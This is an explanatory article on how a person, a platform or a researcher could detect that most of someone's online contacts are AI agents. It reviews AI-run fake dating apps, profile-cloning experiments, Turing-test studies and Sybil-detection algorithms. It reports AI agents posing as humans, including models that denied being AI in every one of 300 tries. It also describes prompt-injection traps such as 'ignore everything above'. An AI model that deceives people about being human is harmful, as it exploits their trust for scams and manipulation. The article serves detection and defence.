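# Detecting the wholesale replacement of a person's social contacts by AI agents

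## What does it mean for a person's contacts to be replaced by AI agents?

People keep up much of their friendship, family life and work through online accounts, and they usually trust that the name above a message belongs to whoever wrote it. Language models that can hold a long conversation have made that trust easier to abuse. An AI agent here means a program built on a language model that holds an account or channel and acts in it without a person approving each message. A person's social contacts have been replaced wholesale when most of the contacts he or she writes to online are such agents. Computer scientists were studying fake accounts on social networks well before programs could chat convincingly, so the question of whether the person, the platform or an outside investigator could detect the replacement is partly an old one.

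Suppose a person has 100 online contacts and believes they are all people, but 80 are AI agents. The other 20 are human and write their own messages. A contact here is anyone the person exchanges messages with online, such as a cousin, a colleague or someone met in a game. Nobody seems to have tested this whole case in an experiment, so the evidence covers only parts of it, and much of that evidence is about bots in general. Applying such results to one person's contacts requires inference.

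A proportion close to this has occurred in practice, though only in dating. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a network of fake dating apps among the abuses of the company's AI model, Claude. A China-based studio ran more than 20 variants of the app for users in the United States, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), and three in four profiles were AI. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, according to *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), while the apps advertised their members as real people. Part-time human workers stepped in when a user asked for a video call or a photograph, and the software marked users who had begun to suspect a bot. The apps' users presumably still had friends and colleagues elsewhere, so the 75% is a share of one app's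 matches, not of anyone's total contacts.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) priced a romance scam in a simulated online environment and found that agents on moderately sized open-source models cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. Very small models could not sustain the scam, and the safety features of the most advanced models held up against it. Yet the dating apps ran on Claude, perhaps because safeguards detect paid flirting less reliably than outright fraud.

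### The Truman Show and the feed full of bots

In *Your Own Private Truman Show*, Bergstrom and West raise a related worry. They warn that generative AI threatens to put everyone in the position of the man in the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, who does not know that his life is a television programme and that his wife and friends are paid actors. They describe a personal language model that stands between each reader and the internet, picks out information to suit that reader's beliefs, and agrees when the reader is wrong. Bergstrom and the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu make much the same argument in Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, and add that personalised agents could cut people off from genuine connections with each other.

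Both texts leave the film's false friends out of their arguments. The danger they describe lies in what people read, and the reader may know that a machine is supplying it. The 100-contact case follows the film more closely because the friends themselves are false.

It also differs from a social media feed full of bots. Bots in a feed, including the coordinated groups that researchers call AI swarms, address a crowd. Many people see the same posts and can compare notes, a researcher can collect them, and a reader who has doubts can ask a friend. An agent among someone's contacts writes to that one person, in private, and can draw on everything the person has told it. Asking a friend helps less, too: a contact picked at random from the 100 is an agent four times out of five. (Engineers know a similar predicament among computers as an eclipse attack, in which an attacker controls all the machines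 that a given machine talks to.)

### Three routes into a circle of contacts

Agents could come to fill 80 of the 100 places by different routes, and the route matters a good deal for detection.

An invented contact is an agent posing as a person the user had not known before. Malwarebytes' *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (2026) describes what look like examples. The developer Álvaro Martínez Majado chatted with several accounts on X that promoted paid adult pages. They opened with similar messages, asked broadly the same questions about where he lived and what he did, and claimed to live in his city. An old-fashioned script could have done this much. Majado then sent one account an instruction, encoded as hexadecimal numbers, to reply with the single word "Pineapple", and it did. When he asked another for an answer of exactly 12 characters, it sent one of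 11 and then acknowledged the mistake. He also received voice notes in which a voice read out a timestamp or a username he had supplied.

None of this proves that a language model was used. A simple bot could contain a hexadecimal decoder, and a person could have recorded the voice notes. Malwarebytes considers a hybrid plausible, in which fixed scripts steer the conversation towards a sale and a model handles whatever the scripts don't cover. If that is right, even a user's clever tests would give ambiguous results.

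An impersonated contact is an agent posing as someone the user already knows, through a copied or stolen account. *All Your Contacts Are Belong to Us* (Bilge, Strufe and colleagues, 2009) reports the classic experiment, which predates modern language models. The researchers wrote a program that copied the names and photographs of five consenting Facebook users into duplicate profiles, then sent friend requests to everyone on the users' friend lists, 705 people in all. They included no explanatory message because they wanted to test the attack at its weakest. Even so, each clone had more than 60% of its requests accepted, and one had 90%. As a control, the researchers sent the same people requests from five invented profiles with random names and pictures. Acceptance stayed below 30% for four of these and reached 40% for the fifth, which showed an attractive woman.

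They also tried copying people's profiles to a site those people had never joined. With permission, they created LinkedIn accounts for five members of the business network XING. The program found 78 of the five members' 443 XING contacts on LinkedIn, and 44 of those 78 accepted connection requests from the copied accounts. This kind of copy is harder to spot because the site has no original profile to compare it with.

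Many of the people who accepted wrote to the clones as if to their friends. Four people warned the real owner that something odd was going on, but most of those who grew suspicious had already accepted the request. The experiment used only five cloned profiles, and their owners knew about it and did not react to the warnings at once, which helped the clones succeed. The program also never had to keep up a conversation. Bilge and colleagues found that people accepted requests from a familiar name and face about twice as often as requests from a stranger. A language model could carry on the conversation after that.

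A delegated contact is a real person who lets an agent write in his or her place. Dating is again where most of the evidence lies. Drafting messages to matches and interpreting their replies is the most common use of AI in the search for romance, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Surveys give some idea of how common:

| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
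|---|---|---|
| Match and the Kinsey Institute, 2025 | US singles | 26% used AI to enhance their dating |
| Arrows, a matchmaking company, February 2026 | 1,008 US singles | 54% had used AI for some part of dating |
| Aisle, a dating app, 2026 | 8,240 urban Indian singles | 51.2% run dating messages through AI before sending |

The figures come from Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot*, VICE's *AI Flirting or Digital Catfishing?* and FHM India's *Half of India's singles now let AI check their dating texts* (2026) respectively. The questions differ too much for the rows to show a trend, and companies in the dating business were involved in all three surveys. More importantly, the surveys count people who get help. Someone who asks a chatbot for an opening line, reads it and presses send has approved the message, so they are not a delegated contact.

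Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, make the same distinction between assistance, where the user remains the author of record, and delegation, where an agent holds the conversation. They analysed a dating platform's survey of 2,617 users, conducted mostly in Russian, about an agent that would message matches for them. Of the respondents, 40.7% were more willing to send their own agent than to deal with someone else's, and 2.1% showed the opposite preference. Respondents were judging mock-ups, so the survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Still, people who want to use an agent but would rather not deal with someone else's have an obvious motive to conceal that they are using one.

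The line between help and delegation is blurred. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied 131 public posts, videos and articles and coined the term "covert triad" for a relationship that looks like two people but includes an AI that only one of them knows about. In their view, a spelling check does not create a triad, but the AI becomes a third party once it interprets the partner and proposes what to say and why. By that standard, a man who approves every message may still be passing on the AI's interpretation of his girlfriend. The count of 80 uses a stricter test, under which a contact is an agent only if nobody approves each message. This test gives odd results in borderline cases. For example, the part-time workers on the fake dating apps do not count as agents, even though they chose each message from three that the software had drafted.

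### What the routes look like in the network

Much research on fake accounts uses the social graph, a network in which accounts are points and friendships or follows are links. A Sybil account is one of many accounts that look like separate people but that one party controls. An attack edge is a link between a Sybil account and a real person's account. Suppose one operator invented all 80 false contacts on one platform and each is linked to the person as a friend. The person's account then has 80 attack edges and 20 ordinary links.

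Delegation leaves the social graph unchanged, because each account still belongs to a real person and keeps its existing friendships, even though an agent now writes the messages. If all 80 contacts had delegated their messages, the graph would contain no Sybil accounts or attack edges. The effect of impersonation on the graph depends on the method. A cloned account is a new node that must form each link separately, as the clones on Facebook did, whereas a thief who takes over an existing account also gets its friendships. Bilge and colleagues distinguish their cloning from a Sybil attack, which they describe as creating many pseudonymous identities to subvert a reputation system. But an operator who ran dozens of clones would hold Sybil accounts in the sense used here.

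### Who can see what

A person whose contacts may have been replaced has the full text of 100 conversations and knows when each message arrived. They can also ask for a phone call or a meeting, which no outside researcher can do for them. But they can't see most of the network. They may be able to open a contact's friend list, but not to see whom that contact writes to, how often, or whether the same sentences went to 50 other people. Majado noticed the shared script only because he was talking to several of the accounts at once. Verification badges do little against delegation because, as Fike (2026) points out in *'Chatfishing' Is Becoming a Thing on Dating Apps*, photo verification can confirm who someone is without showing who comes up with the replies.

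A platform has the social graph, the timing of every message and often the text as well, unless end-to-end encryption hides it. That is far more than any user can see. But a platform only has data on its own activity, and a person's 100 contacts may be spread over a messaging app, two social networks and an email account, so no company sees them all. Platforms also aren't always neutral, since the fake dating apps operated the fake contacts themselves.

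Outside researchers rely on public data, and how much is public depends on each site's settings. In 2009, Facebook let strangers see friend lists by default but not personal details, while LinkedIn showed a member's contacts only to confirmed contacts. Bilge and colleagues were able to collect more than five million public profiles with contact lists from two German-language networks, StudiVZ and MeinVZ. Such crawling captures a large part of a social graph but no private messages. Since replacement happens in private messages, an outsider usually needs the user or the platform to hand over data.

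The company that supplied the language model discovered the dating apps, because the agents' side of the conversations passed through its service. If an operator runs an open-source model on private hardware, no supplier can see the conversations this way. Francis, Bright and Gallacher found that open-source models were the best suited to the job.

Interpreting an alarm requires knowing the detector's false positive rate, which is the share of real people it wrongly flags, and the base rate, which is the share of accounts or contacts that are agents. Among the 100 contacts in the case, a detector that catches 90% of agents and has a false positive rate of 5% would flag 72 of the 80 agents and one of the 20 real people, so an alarm would almost always be right. On a platform with a million accounts, of which 1% are agents, the same detector would correctly flag 9,000 agents and wrongly flag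 49,500 people, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

So a detector too crude for a platform to act on could serve someone whose contacts have been replaced very well. But that person does not know the base rate of AI agents among their contacts. Someone with 80 false contacts and someone with none both start out believing that practically everyone they write to is real, so either would reasonably dismiss a first alarm as an error.

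## Would the person notice from the conversations alone?

The person might at first notice only that a chat feels off. How reliable that feeling is depends on whom they are judging and for how long. Researchers have often tested whether people can tell within a few minutes if a stranger is an AI, but rarely over days. They know least about imitations of someone the person knows well, which matter most if agents take over existing friendships.

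### Judging a stranger in a few minutes

People used to be fairly good at spotting fake accounts. *Social Turing Tests*, by Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, reports a study from early 2012 in which computer scientists, paid online workers and students judged which profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren were fake. The researchers counted a profile as fake if at least half of a group said it was. By that rule, the computer scientists missed 3% to 16% of the fakes, depending on the network and country, and never labelled a real user as fake. The paid workers missed 19% to 63% of the fakes and labelled at most 2% of real users as fake.

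The judges never talked to the accounts, though, and some of the fake profiles contained clues that they were fake. Several Chinese judges noticed that people had written on a profile's wall asking its owner whether they knew him and why he had sent them a friend request.

An agent built on a language model can answer such questions. The usual test of how well it does so is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. They told some of the models little more than to convince the judge that they were human. They also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet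 culture and uses slang. The table shows how often the judge picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Student judges | Paid judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |
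| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 had a persona, the judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, since they usually recognized ELIZA as a machine. Anyone who sets out to deceive will supply a persona, so the top two rows are the ones that apply to a false contact.

More time doesn't seem to help the judge enough to tell models from humans. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants, 15-minute games and GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Models still passed as human, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

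Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave their 36 judges even longer, with no time limit and games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, because models learn from much less Finnish text than English and because everyday Finnish differs considerably from the formal language. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 picked the model and three were too unsure to count. The model had also written its own persona instructions. Bergen had suggested that the models in the earlier tests could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take. If newer models can work this out themselves, an operator no longer needs to be skilled at writing personas.

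People often trust the wrong clues. In the Finnish games, verdicts based on language, such as slang or a missing comma, were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they probed for typical weaknesses of language models, but they did so in only 24 of 178 exchanges, and the advantage could be due to luck. Jones and Bergen's judges also cited writing style more often than any other reason for their verdicts.

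In all of these games the judge knew that one of two partners was a machine, but a person with 100 contacts gets no such hint.

### Judging a stranger over days or months

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each, and told them that both partners were people. One was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers built it to text like a person: it split long replies into bursts, added small typos, delayed its answers, restarted the conversation after a silence and went offline at night. The agent and the human partners worked from similar personas and a common plan, which the researchers had drawn from romance scammers' playbooks.

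The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partner and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% installed the agent's app while 18% installed the human's. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the human recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app. The human partners were also university recruits with six hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better.

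Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them dismissed their doubts. When the agent forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, an apology for being forgetful was enough to reassure them. One volunteer asked her partner whether he was using AI to reply and accepted the answer that he was typing between work projects.

After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight can make an old oddity seem more telling, but random guessing would have been right only about 11 times. The messages must have contained real clues, which the volunteers had had no reason to consider together. If a person learned that 80 of their 100 contacts were agents, they might therefore sort them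 fairly well, but otherwise they would go on explaining away one oddity at a time.

The study was small, its volunteers came mostly from a university, and 10 of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out. It also lasted only a week, which is a short time in a friendship. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit ran for longer, but it took place in public.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the university ran dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and earned 137 "deltas", the mark a poster awards to a comment that changed or seriously challenged their view. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers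 secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

The forum had 3.8 million users and strict rules, yet its moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them (Ho, 2025). Reddit had not known either. Individual readers may well have doubted some comments, but each would have seen only a few, and a debate with a stranger requires much less than a friendship does. Willison points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that human researchers also reviewed the comments before posting them. They were looking for harmful content but could have removed giveaways as well. Because they approved the comments, the accounts were not AI agents in the strict sense used here.

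The main ethical objection was that the people in the debates had never agreed to take part. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but they were not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit banned all the accounts and that the researchers decided not to publish their results. An experiment on wholesale replacement would have to deceive someone about most of their friends, so an ethics committee would probably reject it.

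### Judging an imitation of someone familiar

People know how their friends write, which in theory should make an impersonated contact easier to catch than an invented one. The evidence is thin, since the three relevant studies included imitations of just 14 people in total.

The largest study is *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), in which 114 acquaintances of 12 people chatted for three minutes at a time with either the person they knew or a model imitating that person. The acquaintances knew that they might be talking to an AI. The best imitation came from a small open-source model that was further trained on the person's own messages and given a memory of past events. Acquaintances mistook it for the real person in 44% of conversations. Larger commercial models, which had the same kind of memory but only instructions and a sample chat to work from, passed as the person in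 at most 25%, mostly because they sounded too enthusiastic. The extra training cost less than $5 in computing, and 500 sample exchanges were enough to match the best commercial model.

The judges accepted the real person only 71% of the time. Someone equally suspicious of 100 genuine contacts would wrongly doubt 29 of them. Being close to the person didn't help much by itself: friends and even siblings did badly if they seldom texted them. Someone who texts a contact every day is probably more likely to notice a replacement than a sibling who rarely does.

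Knowing someone does help somewhat in telling their messages from imitations. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build several imitations, then mixed the volunteer's answers to a set of questions with the imitations' answers. Seven acquaintances ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the imitations to the real answers. Both groups judged single replies, so nobody could ask a follow-up question.

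Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, came closest to testing what an unsuspecting friend would notice. They built an AI copy of one of the paper's authors from a decade of chats and invited 20 of his friends to play a guessing game. Each friend chatted for up to ten minutes with the author and the copy, believing both were people, and had to say which was really him. Thirteen chose the author and seven chose the copy. In a separate round, ten of the friends chose between the copy and another friend who was pretending to be the author, and seven chose the copy. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it.

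The copy tended to overdo the author's habits, using too many emojis and repeating "Yo bruh" in the same format. It also did not push back at an insult as he would have. But people also found it hard to recognise a friend when no machine was involved. In an all-human version of the game, with 30 students in groups who knew each other well, the judge picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds. Ten minutes of text about rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper may not reveal much about who is writing.

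All three studies used models that are now well behind the best, so current ones would probably do better. But the chats were short, and a person who doesn't notice a copy in ten minutes may notice it over a month. Nobody seems to have tested whether a person would notice after weeks of messages from a copy of a close friend.

A delegated contact has further advantages, because the agent can learn from the friend's real messages with the friend's permission, and the friend can take over whenever a conversation becomes difficult. Software for this is already available. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The plugin does not notify the people at the other end.

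### Questions that test a contact

Besides reading closely, a suspicious person can ask whether they are talking to an AI, but this simple check is close to useless. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of the question, such as "Are you a bot?", to three commercial models that they had instructed to pose as a person. They asked each version 20 times per model, and the models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (Stanford HAI, 2021) proposed requiring every autonomous AI to identify itself when asked, using a cryptographic token. Without such a rule, the person learns almost nothing from a "no", though a "yes" is still informative, however the agent reached them.

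Questions about shared memories work better, especially against an impersonator who has only a copied public profile, because the profile won't reveal what two friends quarrelled about on holiday. Wellyanto and colleagues banned questions such as what the judge had given the author for his birthday, because such questions would have made the game trivial. One judge still recognised the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The copy had seen the same exchange but did not pick up on the reference.

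Questions about a shared past are less likely to catch someone who has stolen an account along with its old messages. In Shi and colleagues' tests, adding a memory of the person's past raised the best model's human-likeness on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, where the real people scored 5.1. As models get better at searching an archive, the check will depend more on things the two friends never put in writing. Real friends also forget, so a wrong answer proves little. The check fails altogether against a delegated contact, because the agent can ask the friend. An invented contact shares no past with the person except the chat itself, and even there Gressel's agent got away with forgetting a name.

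The person could also ask about current events or the contact's surroundings. Judges in the study by Shi and colleagues consistently caught the models with questions about recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, and did well by asking where the other person was. Jones and Bergen had put recent news into their models' instructions, and questions about the weather were among the least effective in their games. This difference suggests that the results of such questions depend on what information the model has been given. An agent with web access can look up recent match results and local weather, so these questions now work only against badly equipped agents. An agent impersonating a real friend would find it harder to look up where that friend is, but one posing as an invented contact can claim to be anywhere.

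Surprise requests test the model's behaviour and could in principle expose an agent by any of the three routes. Jones and Bergen's judges were most often right when they typed nonsense or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may simply have been better judges. In *IMPersona*, similar tricks worked less well, largely because the judges knew only old ones. Gressel and colleagues suggest tasks at which people still beat language models, such as certain kinds of counting. Majado's demand that an account on X write a message of exactly 12 characters was a test of this type.

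Each of these tests relies on a weakness of particular models, and developers keep fixing such weaknesses. A person would need new tests and a way to know which still worked. The results are also hard to interpret, because a real sister who receives a string of nonsense or a counting exercise may ignore it, make a joke or answer wrongly, and a well-instructed agent can do the same.

### Hidden instructions

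Language models sometimes obey commands in text they were only supposed to read, and some websites now use this to keep agents out. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). The sender had checked the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, and found 257 that required a written application. Eight contained an instruction meant for machines. The largest forum's form instructs bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24+24. Another form includes an instruction, in 59 characters that are invisible on the screen, to list "safety" as an interest.

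The email describes public forms and links to a tool for checking the count, whether a machine or a person wrote it. It doesn't show that any of the eight traps has ever caught an agent. Its sender concedes that only naive models will fall for the traps, and that only three of them require something a script could check.

In a private chat, the same trick could expose even a delegated contact, as long as a model reads the incoming message. Majado's "Pineapple" test on X was similar but wrote the command in hexadecimal numbers rather than invisible characters. A genuine friend would see nothing odd in a message with invisible characters, but may well answer 48 to a visible "24+24" for fun. The operator can remove invisible characters before the model receives the message, or use a model that has learned to ignore commands in incoming messages. A contact who follows the command is therefore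 probably using a model, but one who doesn't may be a person or a better agent.

### Voice notes and video calls

AI is easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for systems that listen and talk, human judges correctly classified 73% of the spoken dialogues. Judges did much worse against the best models in text, although the tests differ too much for a strict comparison. Asking an AI for a second opinion wouldn't have helped, since the nine models tested as judges averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%.

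A voice note is weaker evidence than a live conversation, because the sender has time to prepare it. Having the sender read a timestamp or username aloud, as in Majado's tests, rules out an old recording but not a synthetic voice or a worker who records notes on request. If someone is impersonating a contact the person already knows, the person can compare the voice with the one they remember, until the impersonator obtains a convincing copy.

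Live video is harder for an operator to fake, but organised scammers have already adapted to it. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They class synthetic faces and voices as routine there, meaning that at least 75% of interviewees reported them. One example is a brief "verification" call with a swapped face. Some compounds have a stand-in take the call instead, as the fake dating apps did.

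A video call with an invented contact shows at most that someone was available for a few minutes. It is more informative when the contact is impersonated, because the person knows the friend's face and manner and can ask about old times, leaving the agent little time to search an archive. Better face-swapping will reduce that advantage. A video call can't detect delegation, because the friend on the call is real. The friend can talk for half an hour about things only the two of them know, then let the agent write the next message.

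## How does the pattern of friendships expose fake accounts?

An operator who runs 80 fake accounts can choose their names and photographs and have a language model write all their posts. The operator can link the accounts to one another just as easily, by both sending and accepting the friend requests. But a link to a real person requires that person's agreement. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) gives this as the reason for studying the social graph, because an operator can fake a profile completely but has little control over how the account connects to real people. An agent that chats well may get more of its requests accepted, but each person still has to agree.

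Most graph methods therefore model a network under attack as two regions, one of real accounts and one of fakes, with few attack edges between them. Creating a thousand more fakes does not give an operator any more attack edges. This model fits invented contacts best, since a stolen account keeps its old friendships and delegation doesn't change the graph.

### How cut off is a group?

Conductance measures how separate a group of accounts is from the rest of the network. It is the number of links that leave the group divided by the sum of its members' link counts. In a group of five friends who all know each other, each has four links inside the group, for a sum of 20. If the group has only one link to an outsider, the sum is 21 and the conductance is 1/21, or about 0.05. If each friend instead had four links to outsiders, 20 links would leave the group, the sum would be 40, and the conductance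 would be 0.5. A low value means that the group is nearly cut off. The conductance of a whole network is the lowest conductance of any group in it, excluding groups whose link counts add up to more than half of the network's total.

A random walk is a path that moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. After enough steps, it is about equally likely to have just crossed any link in the network, wherever it started. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. Low conductance lengthens the mixing time, because a walk that starts inside a nearly cut-off group has few ways out. Researchers call a network fast mixing if its mixing time grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts, so that a network ten times as large needs just a few more steps.

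Researchers disagree about whether real friendship networks mix this fast. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues found in *SybilLimit* that 10 to 20 steps were enough in large samples from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of co-authors. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, cites later measurements showing slower mixing, because real people also form tight groups with few links between them.

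Alvisi and colleagues also tested whether conductance was the right thing to measure. They took a 2007 sample of 63,392 Facebook accounts in New Orleans, with 816,886 links, and used an exact copy as the fake region, so that nothing in its internal structure could distinguish it from a real network. They joined the two halves with either a small or a large number of attack edges. In the table, the diameter is the greatest distance between any two accounts, and the clustering coefficient is the average share of a person's friends who are also friends with each other.

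| Property of the network | No attack | 8,119 attack edges | 81,434 attack edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Conductance (estimate) | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The weaker attack hardly changed the diameter or the clustering coefficient, but it cut the conductance to a quarter of its original value. The stronger attack brought the conductance back to that value. With 81,434 attack edges, the fake region has a conductance of about 0.047, which is higher than the 0.020 that some group of real users had before any attack. The sparsest division in the network is therefore no longer the one between real and fake accounts.

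Simply looking for the most cut-off group can also fail badly. Alvisi and colleagues examined an algorithm that builds a group by repeatedly adding whichever neighbouring account gives the lowest conductance. They designed a chain of fake accounts, attached to one honest account by two links, that made the algorithm admit the entire fake region. More careful methods use random walks instead.

### SybilLimit and SybilGuard

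Yu and colleagues designed SybilLimit for peer-to-peer systems, where no central company sees the whole graph. SybilLimit lets one account, the verifier, decide whether to accept another, the suspect.

Alvisi and colleagues explain the core of it with a simplified test. If the network has m links, the verifier and the suspect each pick about √m of them at random. The verifier accepts the suspect if the two samples have at least one link in common. In the Facebook graph, √816,886 is about 904. Each of the verifier's 904 links has a chance of 904 in 816,886 of also being in the suspect's sample, so on average there is one match. The chance of at least one match is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. (The same arithmetic explains why two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.)

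A test that rejects 37% of real people would be of little use, but slightly larger samples help a lot. Alvisi and colleagues used samples of 1.5√m in their experiments, which raises the chance of a match to about 89% by the same formula. If the two accounts belonged to networks with no links between them, their samples could never match.

An account gets its sample by sending out short random walks and recording the last link of each. Accounts cannot be trusted to report their own samples, because a fake would lie, so the full protocol works as follows.

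1. Every account draws up a random but fixed table that pairs each of its links with another. A walk that arrives by one link always leaves by its partner.
2. The suspect sends its public key, which serves as its identity, along such a walk. The walk lasts as many steps as the mixing time, say ten. The account at the end records the key under the last link, and each link has room for only one key in each direction.
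3. The suspect repeats this about √m times, with new tables each time, and so registers its key in about √m places.
4. The verifier sends out about √m walks of its own and notes where they end.
5. The two compare their lists. If a link appears on both, the verifier asks the account at the end of that link whether it really holds the suspect's key.
6. The verifier keeps a count of how many suspects it has accepted through each of its links, and rejects a suspect who would push one count far above the average.

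The fixed tables limit where fakes can register, because two walks that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. Even if a million fakes sit behind one attack edge, all their walks across it follow a single path, so with ten-step walks they can register in at most ten places per round, or 10√m places over √m rounds. The verifier has √m links to compare with these, and the network has 2m places, counting both directions of each link. The expected number of matches is therefore 10√m × √m / 2m, or five for each attack edge, regardless of the size of the network or the number of fakes.

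Some of the verifier's own walks will cross an attack edge into the fake region, where the operator can register as many keys as it likes. The counts in step 6 limit how many fakes get in this way. Short walks also help. Yu and colleagues had shown that a walk from a randomly chosen real account crosses an attack edge with probability at most the number of attack edges times the number of steps, divided by the number of real accounts. With a million real accounts, 10,000 attack edges and ten steps, this limit is 10%.

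Their theorem states that nearly every honest verifier accepts nearly all honest accounts, and that the number of fakes it accepts per attack edge grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. This holds if the real region is fast mixing and there are not too many attack edges. In a simulated network of a million honest accounts, verifiers accepted about ten fakes per attack edge.

SybilGuard, the group's earlier protocol, did much worse than SybilLimit. Each account sent out one very long walk, and a verifier accepted a suspect if their two walks crossed. A long walk is more likely to enter the fake region, and it gives fakes more places to register. In the same simulated network, SybilGuard let in about 2,000 fakes per attack edge, and beyond about 15,000 attack edges it set no limit. SybilLimit still capped the number of fakes at up to about 100,000 attack edges. An operator who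 wanted fakes to outnumber the million real accounts would have needed about 500 attack edges against SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 against SybilLimit.

No method that relies on mixing time can exclude every fake. Yu and colleagues proved this by taking any fast-mixing network and attaching a small cluster of fakes to each of several real accounts by a single link. The enlarged network still mixes fast, so a test of mixing cannot detect the fakes.

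That limit does little to protect someone with 80 false contacts. Each fake has its own attack edge, and at ten fakes per edge, SybilLimit's guarantee would tolerate 800 fakes across those 80 edges. The protocol protects a network from thousands of fakes that share a few links to real users, for instance to rig a vote. A circle of false friends is small, and each of its members has persuaded a real person to accept a link, even if it was the same person each time.

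### Ranking accounts from trusted seeds

A company that can see its whole friendship graph does not need accounts to check each other. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues worked with the Spanish social network Tuenti to build SybilRank for such companies, and they describe it in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. SybilRank starts from accounts known to belong to real people, called seeds, and ranks every other account by how easily short random walks from the seeds reach it.

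The calculation treats the chance that a walk reaches an account as an amount of trust. The company divides a fixed total of trust among the seeds. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its neighbours in equal shares and receives a share of each neighbour's trust. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, the company stops, divides each account's trust by its number of links and sorts the accounts by the result.

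Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five real accounts and four fakes, joined by one attack edge. They place 648 units of trust on two of the real accounts. After four rounds, the real accounts hold 550 units and the fakes hold 98. Every real account has at least 30 units per link, while no fake has more than 18. If the process ran for more than 50 rounds, trust would spread until every account held 27 units per link, and the ranking would no longer distinguish real accounts from fakes. The method works only because trust crosses the attack edge slowly and the company stops the process before trust evens out.

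Dividing by the number of links keeps a real newcomer with three friends from ranking below a fake with 300 links to other fakes. Cao and colleagues prove that, if attack edges fall at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of fakes per attack edge that rank above real accounts grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. SybilLimit's guarantee is much the same. In their system, staff check accounts from the bottom of the list upwards to decide which are fake.

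Personalised PageRank, a relative of the method Google used to rank web pages, also spreads trust from a seed but never has to stop early. It uses a random walk that, at each step, jumps back to the seed with a fixed probability and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. If that probability is 1%, the walk takes about 100 steps between jumps. An account's score is the share of time the walk spends there, divided by the account's number of links. Accounts in the seed's community score highest because the walk keeps returning to the seed.

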